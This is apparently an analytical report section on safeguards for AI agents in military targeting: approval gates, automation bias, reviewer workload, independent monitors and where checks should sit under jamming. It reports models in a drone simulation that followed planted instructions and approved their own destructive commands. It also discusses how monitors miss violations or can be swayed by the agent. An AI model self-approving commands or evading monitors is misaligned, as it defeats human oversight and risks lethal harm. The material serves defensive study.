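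If the press reports are right, Minab is evidence of the danger of outdated target-list entries. It is not evidence that a language model chose a school. A gate would have allowed the strike because the aim point matched the outdated entry. The reports also describe warnings that people could ignore. A gate could turn such a warning into a refusal by rejecting every entry whose evidence is older than a set limit. The gate would have to count the age from the day a satellite or drone collected the evidence. If it counted from the day an analyst last opened the file, somebody could renew an entry without looking at anything new.

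If each check took half an hour, checking 1,000 entries against new images would take 500 hours of staff time. At the pace of this campaign, that work would have to be finished before a first day like February 28. A force that can't do the checking can attack fewer targets or accept older evidence, and the expiry limit at least requires someone to make that choice.

No-strike lists go out of date too. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the agency had the wrong location for the intended target, a Yugoslav arms agency, and that the databases meant to catch such mistakes still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. The staff consulted both a target list and a no-strike list, but neither prevented the strike.

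### The duty to verify

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions has long required those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Sari notes that the duty is also customary law, which binds even states that have not ratified the treaty.

Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and establishing which actual person or object the attack will hit. For a named building, a staff can do all four before the mission, so a recent and careful list entry comes close to fulfilling the duty. But if a warehouse has become a shelter since the last images were taken, the staff's decision about its legal status no longer holds.

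Staff can only partly verify a class of targets in advance. They can study a type of radar and conclude that an army's air-defense radars are lawful targets, but they can't establish which radar the weapon will find. Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the particular object under attack and continues until somebody or something has identified it, so nobody can fully meet that duty when they activate the weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross, by contrast, suggests that the operator must fully meet it before launch.

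Sari's reading seems closer to how these weapons work, since nobody can verify an object that nobody has found. But it leaves open who completes the duty to verify after launch. A gate with an independent sensor can help establish which object the weapon has found and whether it fits the profile. It can't determine whether the object is a lawful target, and the Red Cross holds that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. On either view, a person must still verify the target, and a match with a list is only evidence for that person to use.

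The judgment about excessive civilian harm also has to wait for verification, because it applies only to attacks on military objectives. Sari points out that an operator who hasn't fully verified the target at activation can't complete this assessment then either. For example, a commander who approves strikes on "any air-defense radar" has not yet weighed the civilian harm of striking one beside a school.

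The Minab strike has brought this duty into debate. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission went further and called the strike an indiscriminate attack that resulted from a reckless failure to verify the target. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders can't establish what the people who approved the strike knew or what they had time to check.

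What counts as feasible depends partly on a force's tools. A staff with paper files might reasonably argue that it couldn't check the age of every entry on a list of a thousand, but that argument is much weaker for a force whose software can compare every date in a fraction of a second. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features in AI tools that would prevent such harm, so they don't get them.

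## When does human approval stop a bad action?

In the hypothetical drone mission, the commander must verify each target at an approval gate before a strike. When the agent submits a request to attack target 7, the gate holds it until the commander accepts or rejects it on a screen. This protects the people near target 7 only if the agent cannot act without the commander and the commander examines the request carefully. Engineers have good ways to keep an agent from acting alone, but it is much harder to get a tired officer to examine the fortieth request of the night as carefully as the first.

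### Keeping the agent out of the approval channel

Ramos Silva and Burke's DroneServer software requires confirmation before it carries out a dangerous command, but the confirmation request goes to the model, which can approve it itself. This step stopped accidental commands and forged confirmations, but not models that followed planted instructions and kept trying. Some of those models completed the confirmation and carried out a destructive command on a simulated drone.

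Ramos Silva and Burke count only one of the eleven models in the main experiment as having done this. Grok 4.20 did it in all ten trials with reasoning turned off, but refused every time with reasoning turned on. In smaller tests, a model with 4 billion parameters and another with 235 billion also did it, so a larger model is not necessarily safer. The fixed limits still held in these cases, because a model could satisfy them only by proposing a permitted action. The researchers conclude that a stronger confirmation would need a step outside the model's own channel, which they leave for future work.

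An approval has to reach the gate by a route the agent cannot use. A button on the commander's screen is not enough if the agent can operate the same computer. A better design gives the commander a separate device that holds a private key. The gate sends the request to this device, the commander signs it, and the gate checks the signature, as it does with a signed order.

The commander's signature should cover one drone, one target and one munition. The permission table for the drone mission required only "an approval in the last ten minutes", so if the commander approved a strike on target 4 at 14:20, the agent could use that approval to attack target 9 at 14:29. The device must also display the request that the gate received, not the agent's description of it. Otherwise the commander might read about target 4 but sign for an attack on target 9.

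### Keys, switches and coded locks

Armed forces solved much of this problem long before language models. Warships with the Aegis air-defense system have a fire-inhibit switch that a sailor operates with a key. While the switch is set to inhibit, it interrupts the firing circuit, so no missile can launch even if the software orders it to. An agent with full control of the ship's computers couldn't override the switch because it couldn't turn the key.

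The two-person rule for nuclear weapons protects against one person acting alone. At least two authorized people must be present, and each must be able to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized step by the other. In a Minuteman missile launch center, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A gate can apply the same rule by requiring signatures from two signing keys held by different people, so that one stolen key isn't enough to approve an action. However, the rule does not guarantee two independent judgments, because the second person may trust the first without checking.

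Permissive action links, the coded locks on American nuclear weapons, are the closest precedent for requiring human approval before an AI agent acts. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for weapons in Europe, some of which were on aircraft and missiles that allied troops operated. Troops with the weapon cannot arm it until they receive a code from higher command, and some versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

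How well such a lock works depends on how people handle the code. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the unlock codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977 so that the lock would never delay a launch. The Air Force has denied using that code to enable or launch a missile. Either way, a force that cares about speed will be tempted to make approval easier, for example by leaving the signing device unlocked next to the agent's computer.

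A human command can also allow more than the operator intends. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Army then put Patriot launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. By the group's account, a tactical director later ordered launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the system fired automatically, shooting down a US Navy jet and killing the pilot.

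The officer either did not know that the order would release a missile or forgot under pressure. The standby setting kept the machine from firing on its own, but one command both prepared the launchers and allowed them to shoot. An approval that names a single target avoids this mistake, because it cannot authorize a shot at anything else.

### How often people catch a dangerous request

Even a perfectly protected approval step stops nothing if the person approves every request. Coding agents, for example, ask users for permission before they run commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request would not run anything dangerous.

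Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous commands, while a monitoring classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person allowed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
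| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the people or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), hardly more than the classifier alone. If the people's successes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught 6, so people seem to have had particular trouble with the commands the classifier also missed.

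Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default in its own product. It did not report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier blocked. It also found that, among real sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings.

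In everyday use, people approve 97% of permission requests, and 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about command-line requests. This is consistent with people clicking without reading, although a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. On a weapon, however, a person who is tired of approving requests should not be able to turn off the approval requirement.

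Approving strikes resembles this work in that most requests are fine and the reviewer has other things to do. But the 13.6% is not an estimate of how many bad strikes an officer would catch, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, while an officer has training, a legal duty and other people's lives to consider. Bad strikes can also be harder to recognize. A careful tester could spot the dangerous command by reading it, but a request to attack a school under an outdated entry, as apparently happened at Minab, can look exactly like a request to attack a barracks. The decline over a session is probably the result that applies best to officers, since they also get tired and bored, but how much they would decline is unknown.

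### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than it deserves. The Patriot missile crews of 2003 are a standard military example. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system needed a person's consent to fire, and a person approved an engagement against a track the system had misidentified.

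They blame the organization more than the individuals. Army guidance made the automatic mode the default, training was largely rote drills, and the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. Crews also had very little time. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds.

People can also wrongly override a machine that is right. The Navy trained its Aegis crews to rely on their own judgment, and several sailors usually take part in identifying an aircraft. In the *Vincennes* disaster, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Aegis had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, and the crew overrode it. Teaching officers to distrust the machine therefore does not always prevent bad actions.

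In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. So a short introductory course for officers might do harm if it gives them confidence without teaching them where the system fails.

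In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers in 14% of tasks and the public in 23%. According to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), the cadets were also less than half as likely to accept mistaken advice from the AI.

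The result is encouraging, but it may reflect skill at the task as much as training in AI. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. The public got 52% right, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military today. The cadets also made just ten decisions in a survey that took about 12 minutes, so the study provides little evidence about decisions made at the end of a night shift.

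A more reliable agent may make its reviewers worse at catching its mistakes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 500 correct proposals in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

### Twenty seconds per target

*Testing the Limits*, by Shoker and Dorsey, repeats widely cited reports that some Israeli soldiers in Gaza had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. At that pace, one person could validate the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

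The reports rest on anonymous sources, and the Israeli military says its analysts examine targets independently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the accounts of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They think the strikes reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had agreed to accept when identifying targets. If so, a longer review would not have fixed the problem, because the reviewers would have been applying a low standard correctly.

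If r people do nothing but review, and n proposals arrive per hour, each proposal gets 3,600r/n seconds of review time.

| Proposals per hour | One reviewer | Four reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 12 | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 60 | 1 minute | 4 minutes |
| 180 | 20 seconds | 80 seconds |
| 720 | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |

If a proper check takes ten minutes, a reviewer who receives 60 proposals an hour can check six. The other 54 wait, expire or go through with less scrutiny. Six is an upper limit, since reviewers also answer the radio, brief their superiors and need breaks.

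Shoker and Dorsey give a rate of about 1,000 targets a day for the war on Iran. At that rate, one reviewer's post, staffed around the clock, would have 86 seconds for each target. Twenty people who each spent an eight-hour shift only on review would have 9.6 minutes per target, and 2,000 people would have 16 hours. Those staff sizes come from Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, who report that before the war, an American corps used the Maven system and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. Most of those people did jobs other than reviewing targets, and the number who reviewed targets in the Iran campaign does not seem to be public. But some of the people such software replaces might have noticed a mistake.

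Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on September 16, 2026, warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon. Their warning is consistent with the arithmetic, but only the armed forces can supply figures on the reviewers' actual workload.

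### Why keep a person at the gate?

Responsibility is one reason to keep human approval, even if a classifier catches far more dangerous commands than people do. Investigators can question an officer who approved a strike, and a court can punish one who acted recklessly, but an AI agent cannot stand trial. An officer who expects to answer for a decision also has a reason to make it carefully.

This argument fails if the officer never had a real chance to decide. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Someone who approves 180 strikes an hour is in that position. Responsibility justifies an approval gate only when the approver has enough time and information to refuse, and the authority to refuse without being punished.

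People can also use context that nobody thought to write into a rule. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had detected none. He was right. The satellites had registered reflected sunlight as launches. A rule could have required the system to check the radar, but somebody would have had to foresee this failure to write it.

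Petrov's case shows what a useful approver needs. He had a few minutes, a source of information other than the satellites, and an idea of what a real attack would look like. But one success doesn't show how often people succeed, and plenty of other officers might have passed the alarm up the chain of command. Despite its own figures, Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

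### Designing an approval that people can use

The simplest improvement is to ask for approval less often. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Users probably reject some plans because they prefer a different approach rather than because they see a danger, so the higher rate suggests that people read the plans but doesn't prove that they catch more bad actions in them.

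Other gates can reduce the number of actions a human has to approve. In the drone mission, a geofence can check every movement and a counter can track the munitions, so the commander needn't approve either. The commander would sign the order before the mission, with time to study all twelve targets, and then decide on at most two weapon releases. A 2026 monograph from US Army War College Press similarly argues that the Pentagon should define human judgment across the whole engagement instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon.

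Even after approving a plan, a human should still have to approve the weapon release, at least where civilians may be nearby. The agent may change the plan after it is approved, as Scout AI's Fury does.

The approver also needs information that does not come from the agent. If the commander sees only the agent's statement "launcher, no civilians nearby", the commander can judge only whether it sounds plausible. The screen should show the live camera image, the target-list entry with the date of its evidence, and the distance to the nearest protected place, each taken directly from its source. The system could also have the commander identify the object before showing the agent's answer. This takes longer, and some people in the aircraft experiments still abandoned their own answer, but it makes the commander look at the evidence. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research that supports designs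 that make people verify a result independently, and that finds a simplistic explanation can increase misplaced trust.

Seeded test cases address the boredom of reviewing a reliable agent's proposals. Airports already insert images of fictitious weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners examine. A targeting staff could mix false proposals into the real ones, such as a strike on a clinic labeled with a target's number, and count how many the reviewers reject. The gate must block these proposals even if somebody approves them. Reviewers would then see bad proposals regularly, and commanders would learn how often reviewers miss them without waiting for a real mistake.

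Estimating a reviewer's miss rate well takes many test cases. If a reviewer catches all 20 test cases, the miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% would take 299 test cases without a miss. At one test case for every 20 real proposals, the staff would have to process almost 6,000 real proposals to reach 299 test cases. This could work for a headquarters that handles hundreds of targets a day. The drone mission has only two munitions, so its commander would have to practice beforehand in a simulator. The test cases must also resemble real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to spot only the tests.

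An approval gate should refuse an action if nobody answers in time. In some weapons, the person has only a veto, and the system fires unless someone stops it, so a distracted operator has the same effect as one who agrees. A timeout should not block actions that make the situation safer, such as landing or flying home.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defense. It cites research suggesting that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that the benefit of more time levels off after about seven. But part of that research concerns drivers taking over from automated cars, who only need to understand the road ahead, and verifying a target takes much longer. The group calls its minimum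 a precondition for oversight, not a guarantee. That seems right, since the operator in the Tornado case may have had more than five seconds.

Refusal by default is a poor rule for a ship under missile attack, because the crew can die if the answer comes late. It is safer to authorize automatic fire in advance, but only against incoming missiles and aircraft and only for a short period. Most strikes on ground targets are less urgent. A launcher may escape while the commander decides, which is a real loss, but the force can often find it again.

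Refusing proposals by default will not help if reviewers approve everything to clear the queue. The gate can prevent the queue from forming by limiting how many proposals it accepts. With two reviewers and a minimum of five minutes for each proposal, it would accept at most 24 an hour and hold back the rest. The gate can enforce this limit exactly because it only has to count proposals. A commander who wanted more than 24 strikes an hour would first have to add reviewers.

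## What can an independent monitor catch?

A monitor can read every action an agent takes, including the thousands of smaller ones that two reviewers checking 24 proposals an hour have no time to read. It can also estimate things that no rule expresses, while most gates check only what has been written as a rule. It doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, a monitor caught far more than people did. But it makes mistakes, so its value depends on how often it makes them and whether the agent makes the same ones.

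### From a score to a decision

A monitor receives a proposed action and some context, such as the signed order, the agent's recent actions and a camera image, and scores how much the action looks like a violation. The system blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. In the notation of Ray, the monitor flags action a after history τ when s(τ, a) ≥ θ, where s is the score and θ the threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false alarms.

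The score lets a monitor check limits that nobody can define exactly. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent prepares to delete copies on a server that the whole team uses. A list of forbidden commands isn't enough to decide whether this is allowed, because the same command is fine when the user has asked for it. A language model can read the request and estimate whether it covers the deletion. It could also estimate from a video whether a person with raised hands is surrendering.

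An estimate like that may be poor. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models judge explicit content such as violence fairly well, but are worse on subjective criteria and regulated fields such as finance. Different models also gave conflicting verdicts on the same input. Monitors therefore seem weakest on the kind of judgment that rule-based gates leave to them.

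### Why better information matters more than a better rule

Suppose a monitor has only a camera and must block a strike on target 7 whenever someone is near the target. The percentages below are invented.

| What the camera shows | When someone is near | When nobody is near | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty ground | 10% | 80% | 0.125 |
| Smoke or shadow | 30% | 18% | 1.7 |
| A human shape | 60% | 2% | 30 |

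If the monitor blocks a strike only when it detects a human shape, it misses 40% of violations and blocks 2% of permitted strikes. If it also blocks on smoke or shadow, it misses 10% of violations and blocks 20% of permitted strikes. No rule that uses this camera can miss only 10% of violations while blocking fewer permitted strikes, because the monitor already blocks the images that are most common in violations relative to permitted strikes.

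Ray proves the general version using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. For any miss rate β, a rule that blocks the observations with the highest likelihood ratios first achieves the lowest possible false-alarm rate, roc(β). The rule may have to decide borderline cases at random. No combination of models can do better with the same information. Additional information can lower roc(β) and never raises it.

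Suppose the monitor also has a thermal sensor. In the cases with smoke or shadow, the sensor registers body heat 90% of the time when someone is near and 10% of the time when nobody is. If the monitor blocks a strike whenever the camera shows a human shape, or shows smoke or shadow while the sensor registers body heat, it misses 13% of violations and blocks 3.8% of permitted strikes. With the camera alone, a monitor that missed 13% of violations would block at least 18.2% of permitted strikes.

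*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with coding agents. Its system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what the command does and gives a language model a short report. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. The test used 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a safe version that had the same request and command but ran a harmless program. With the report, the share of safe versions the model blocked fell from 61.8% to 1.0%, and the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 17.6% to 7.8%.

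A force can't try out a strike and then undo it, so a monitor on weapon release would have to rely on predicted effects. When Wu and colleagues gave the model predicted effects instead of observed ones, harm fell to 3.9%, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. A weapon monitor might therefore catch many bad strikes only by refusing a large share of good ones. Better sensors would reduce the mistaken refusals that come from uncertainty about present facts, such as whether someone is near the target.

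### Claude Code's auto mode

The most detailed public figures for a monitor in everyday use come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. Auto mode lets the company's coding agent work without asking the user to approve each action. The agent can read files and edit project files without a check, since developers can usually reverse such edits. A classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

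The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the first stage would block the action, the second examines the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. In March, both stages ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier, and removes the results that tools return because hostile text could enter through them. Adding this material back made the classifier worse at catching overreaching actions. This is consistent with Ray's theorem, which concerns the best possible use of information, because a real model can use extra text badly.

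| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate on overreaching actions could be from about 9% to 30%, at 95% confidence. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, one user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, but that request did not authorize overwriting the shared history. A signed order avoids some of this confusion, because nobody has to infer consent from a conversation.

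Newer results are better but measure something else. In August, Anthropic reported a two-week test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use and did not publish a new false-alarm rate.

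An outside test gave much worse figures than Anthropic's. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave the March version tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was deliberately vague. Auto mode missed 81% of the violations. More than a third of the actions were file edits of a kind the classifier never checks. On the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of violations and blocked 31.9% of permitted actions. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to their harder tasks and don't think the two results conflict. A force therefore can't assume that a monitor's error rates on one kind of work will hold for another, especially if its orders are vague.

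### When violations are rare

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, and 5 of them are violations. The 5 is an assumption, since Anthropic did not report how common violations were in its traffic. Applying the March rates for real calls and overreaching actions gives these averages.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| False alarms | 850 | 40 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.5% | 9% |
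| Chance that at least one violation passes | 29% | 61% |

The last row assumes that misses are independent. The monitor has an 83% chance of catching each violation, so its chance of catching all five is 0.83⁵, or 39%. If the five violations are nearly identical, the monitor may catch all of them or none. The chance that at least one gets through then falls from 61% to 17%, but any miss lets all five through.

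Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about ten of every eleven alarms are false because permitted actions are far more common than prohibited ones. If a person spent ten minutes on each alarm, every 10,000 calls would create about 7 hours of work with the two-stage classifier and 142 hours with the fast filter. A force could staff the first workload but probably not the second.

These rates may be good enough for writing code. After a false alarm, the agent usually finds another way to do the task, and auto mode prompts the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Developers can often undo a missed mistake by restoring a backup. Many users would otherwise turn off permission checks, so a monitor that misses 17% is a large improvement for them.

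A missed violation at weapon release can kill people, and no backup can reverse that. A monitor would need a miss rate of about 0.2% to keep the chance of missing at least one of five violations to 1%. Demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence would take about 1,500 test violations without a miss.

Lowering the threshold until the miss rate is acceptable may make the monitor block nearly everything. Ray had 23 models score 132 short instructions, 35 of them violations, and set thresholds with a statistical procedure meant to keep misses below a chosen limit. With a 5% limit, the resulting thresholds made every model block everything. With a 10% limit, Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, blocked 78% of the permitted instructions. Much of this overblocking comes from having so few violations to calibrate on, but a force with few examples would have the same problem.

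A monitor on weapon release should therefore be able to block an action but never authorize one. Any mistake it missed would still have to pass the other gates and get the commander's approval. The monitor could still make the whole system less safe if commanders became less careful because they expected it to catch mistakes.

Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. When Ray ran a small agent on 389 tasks containing planted instructions, 34 attacks succeeded only without the monitor, but 5 succeeded only with it. Another monitor prevented 29 attacks, but 22 new ones succeeded while it was running. Testers need to run whole missions with the monitor on, because replaying recorded actions doesn't show how the agent reacts to a block.

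### What makes a monitor independent

A monitor adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent or if the agent can influence its verdict. The simplest precaution is to keep their conversations and memory separate. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had ten models rate the same actions in a fresh context and as a continuation of the conversation that produced them. The models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implied that it was their own. In one test, this made them five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a malicious instruction. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias.

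The bias was strongest when a model had just generated the action itself. Tests that use actions from other sources can therefore make a self-monitoring agent look more reliable than it is. A shared notebook might cause a related problem, since the monitor would read the agent's description of a vehicle as "the launcher" before examining the image.

Separate credentials keep the agent from changing the monitor. The agent should have no access to the monitor's instructions, threshold or records, and no way to switch it off. The monitor doesn't need a key that can move a drone or release a weapon. Without one, a corrupted monitor can block good actions or let bad ones through to the other gates, but it can't start an attack. Some researchers go further and design monitoring that assumes the watched model is uncooperative.

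Using a different model as the monitor is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because language models often make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain et al. estimate that n models are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, where ρ is the average correlation between the models' errors. For these three models ρ was 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

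Adding more models doesn't help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was worth 2.2 independent votes, and the best single model did about as well as the panel. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

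The evidence is mixed on whether a monitor should come from a different developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, and also among more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were almost equally correlated among leading models from one company and from several. The correlation was much lower, at 0.07, between leading models and small open ones, but the small models were much less accurate. Using a different type of system may not prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and decision models, another kind of automated judge.

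All these studies concern judgments about text, so their correlations may not hold for military actions. As a rough illustration, two monitors that each miss 17% of violations would let 2.9% get past both if their misses were independent, and 10.8% if their misses had a correlation of 0.56.

Different inputs are probably the most valuable form of independence. By Ray's theorem, even a perfect panel can't get more out of a photograph than the photograph contains. If the agent and the monitor both rely on an old database entry that calls a school a barracks, a better model won't necessarily catch the error, but a new image might reveal it. Like the commander, the monitor should get its evidence directly from the sources, and have at least one sensor reading that the agent did not use.

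### What to ask a monitor, and how long it takes

Even an independent monitor can misjudge a long or complicated sequence of actions. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) had six models score tool calls for simulated business tasks, and compared their scores with a conventional program that had the correct answers. On the hardest requests, when the models had no reference answer, agreement with the program was between 77% and 82% for all six, regardless of size. Asking the models to reason step by step barely helped. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that models agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as whether an agent had read a particular file, but struggled to judge from a long log whether the agent had followed its instructions.

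A force should therefore give the monitor narrow questions and leave the record-keeping to ordinary code. A question like "Is anyone visible within 150 m of target 7?" requires the monitor to interpret an image but not to keep track of the whole mission.

A monitor also takes time to answer. Caper's approver took a median of 3.2 seconds and, in the slowest 5% of cases, more than 6.4 seconds. A bus travelling at 50 km/h covers 44 m in 3.2 seconds and 89 m in 6.4. The monitor may therefore report that the road is empty, using data that was accurate seconds earlier, just as a bus arrives. Each verdict should expire within seconds, and the gate should check the faster sensors again before release. Slow monitors are more useful when the agent designates a target or proposes a plan, because there is more time, and are poorly suited to defending a ship against missiles.

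### Error rates for military tasks

Militaries already use models with monitors attached, including OpenAI's classifiers in its Pentagon deployment, but public error rates for military tasks are scarce. Error rates for coding agents can't substitute for them, as the difference between Anthropic's results and those of Ji and colleagues shows. Richard and colleagues point out that operators can calibrate their reliance on a system only if they know how well it performs. An officer who doesn't know whether a monitor misses 2% or 40% of violations can't tell how much to rely on it when it flags nothing.

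A force could estimate a monitor's false-alarm and miss rates by running it alongside human reviewers without letting it block anything. The false-alarm rate would emerge fairly quickly, because permitted actions are common. The miss rate would take much longer, because violations are rare. If 5 calls in 10,000 were violations, collecting 1,500 violations would take three million calls, and reviewers would have to identify the ones the monitor missed. Most of the test cases would therefore have to come from exercises and simulators, and the accuracy of the estimated miss rate would depend on how closely those cases resembled real missions.

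## Where should the check sit when communications can fail?

The commander who approves a strike and the monitor that reviews it may be hundreds of kilometers from the drone. If an enemy jams the radio link, the drone has only the checks it carries. A force therefore has to decide before takeoff which checks go on board, and what the drone may do when it can't reach the others.

### One release request, four places to stop it

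Suppose that at 14:20 in the hypothetical mission, the agent asks for drone 2 to attack target 4. The model runs in a data center, so the cloud service that hosts it receives the request first. The service passes the request to a server on the command network, which holds the signed order and collects the commander's approval. That server radios the vehicle controller, the computer that flies the drone, and the controller signals the weapon when the drone arrives. A designer can put a check in the cloud service, the server, the vehicle controller, or the weapon.

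| Where the check sits | What it has access to | What gets around it | Does it work during jamming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | The agent's instructions and every tool call | Another model, or a person with a radio | No, a refusal can't reach the drone |
| Command network | The order, approvals, cancellations, new intelligence and the other drones' reports | Any transmitter the drone accepts commands from | No, for the same reason |
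| Vehicle controller | The drone's own position, clock, sensors and munitions, and a stored copy of the order | A second connection to the weapon, or altered software | Yes, if its own instruments still work |
| Weapon | Physical signs of launch, and the time since release | A replaced or improvised fuze | Yes |

The checks with the most information are the easiest to cut off from the drone. Only the command network can combine a new satellite image, a cancelled order and a report that another drone has already hit the target. A check in the cloud can't stop a drone that has already received its command. If the drone instead needs the cloud for every action, jamming leaves it unable to attack, which is why some people argue that cloud-only deployment rules out autonomous weapons.

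The vehicle controller seems the best place for the final decision on most limits, because a command from any source has to pass through it. It can't read a shared munitions count while the link is down, though, so the staff should split the limit before takeoff and assign one release to each drone. The drawback is that a drone that finds no target can't transfer its unused release to the other.

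The earlier checks are still worth having while the link works. Each should be able to refuse a request but not overrule a later check's refusal.

### Run-time assurance

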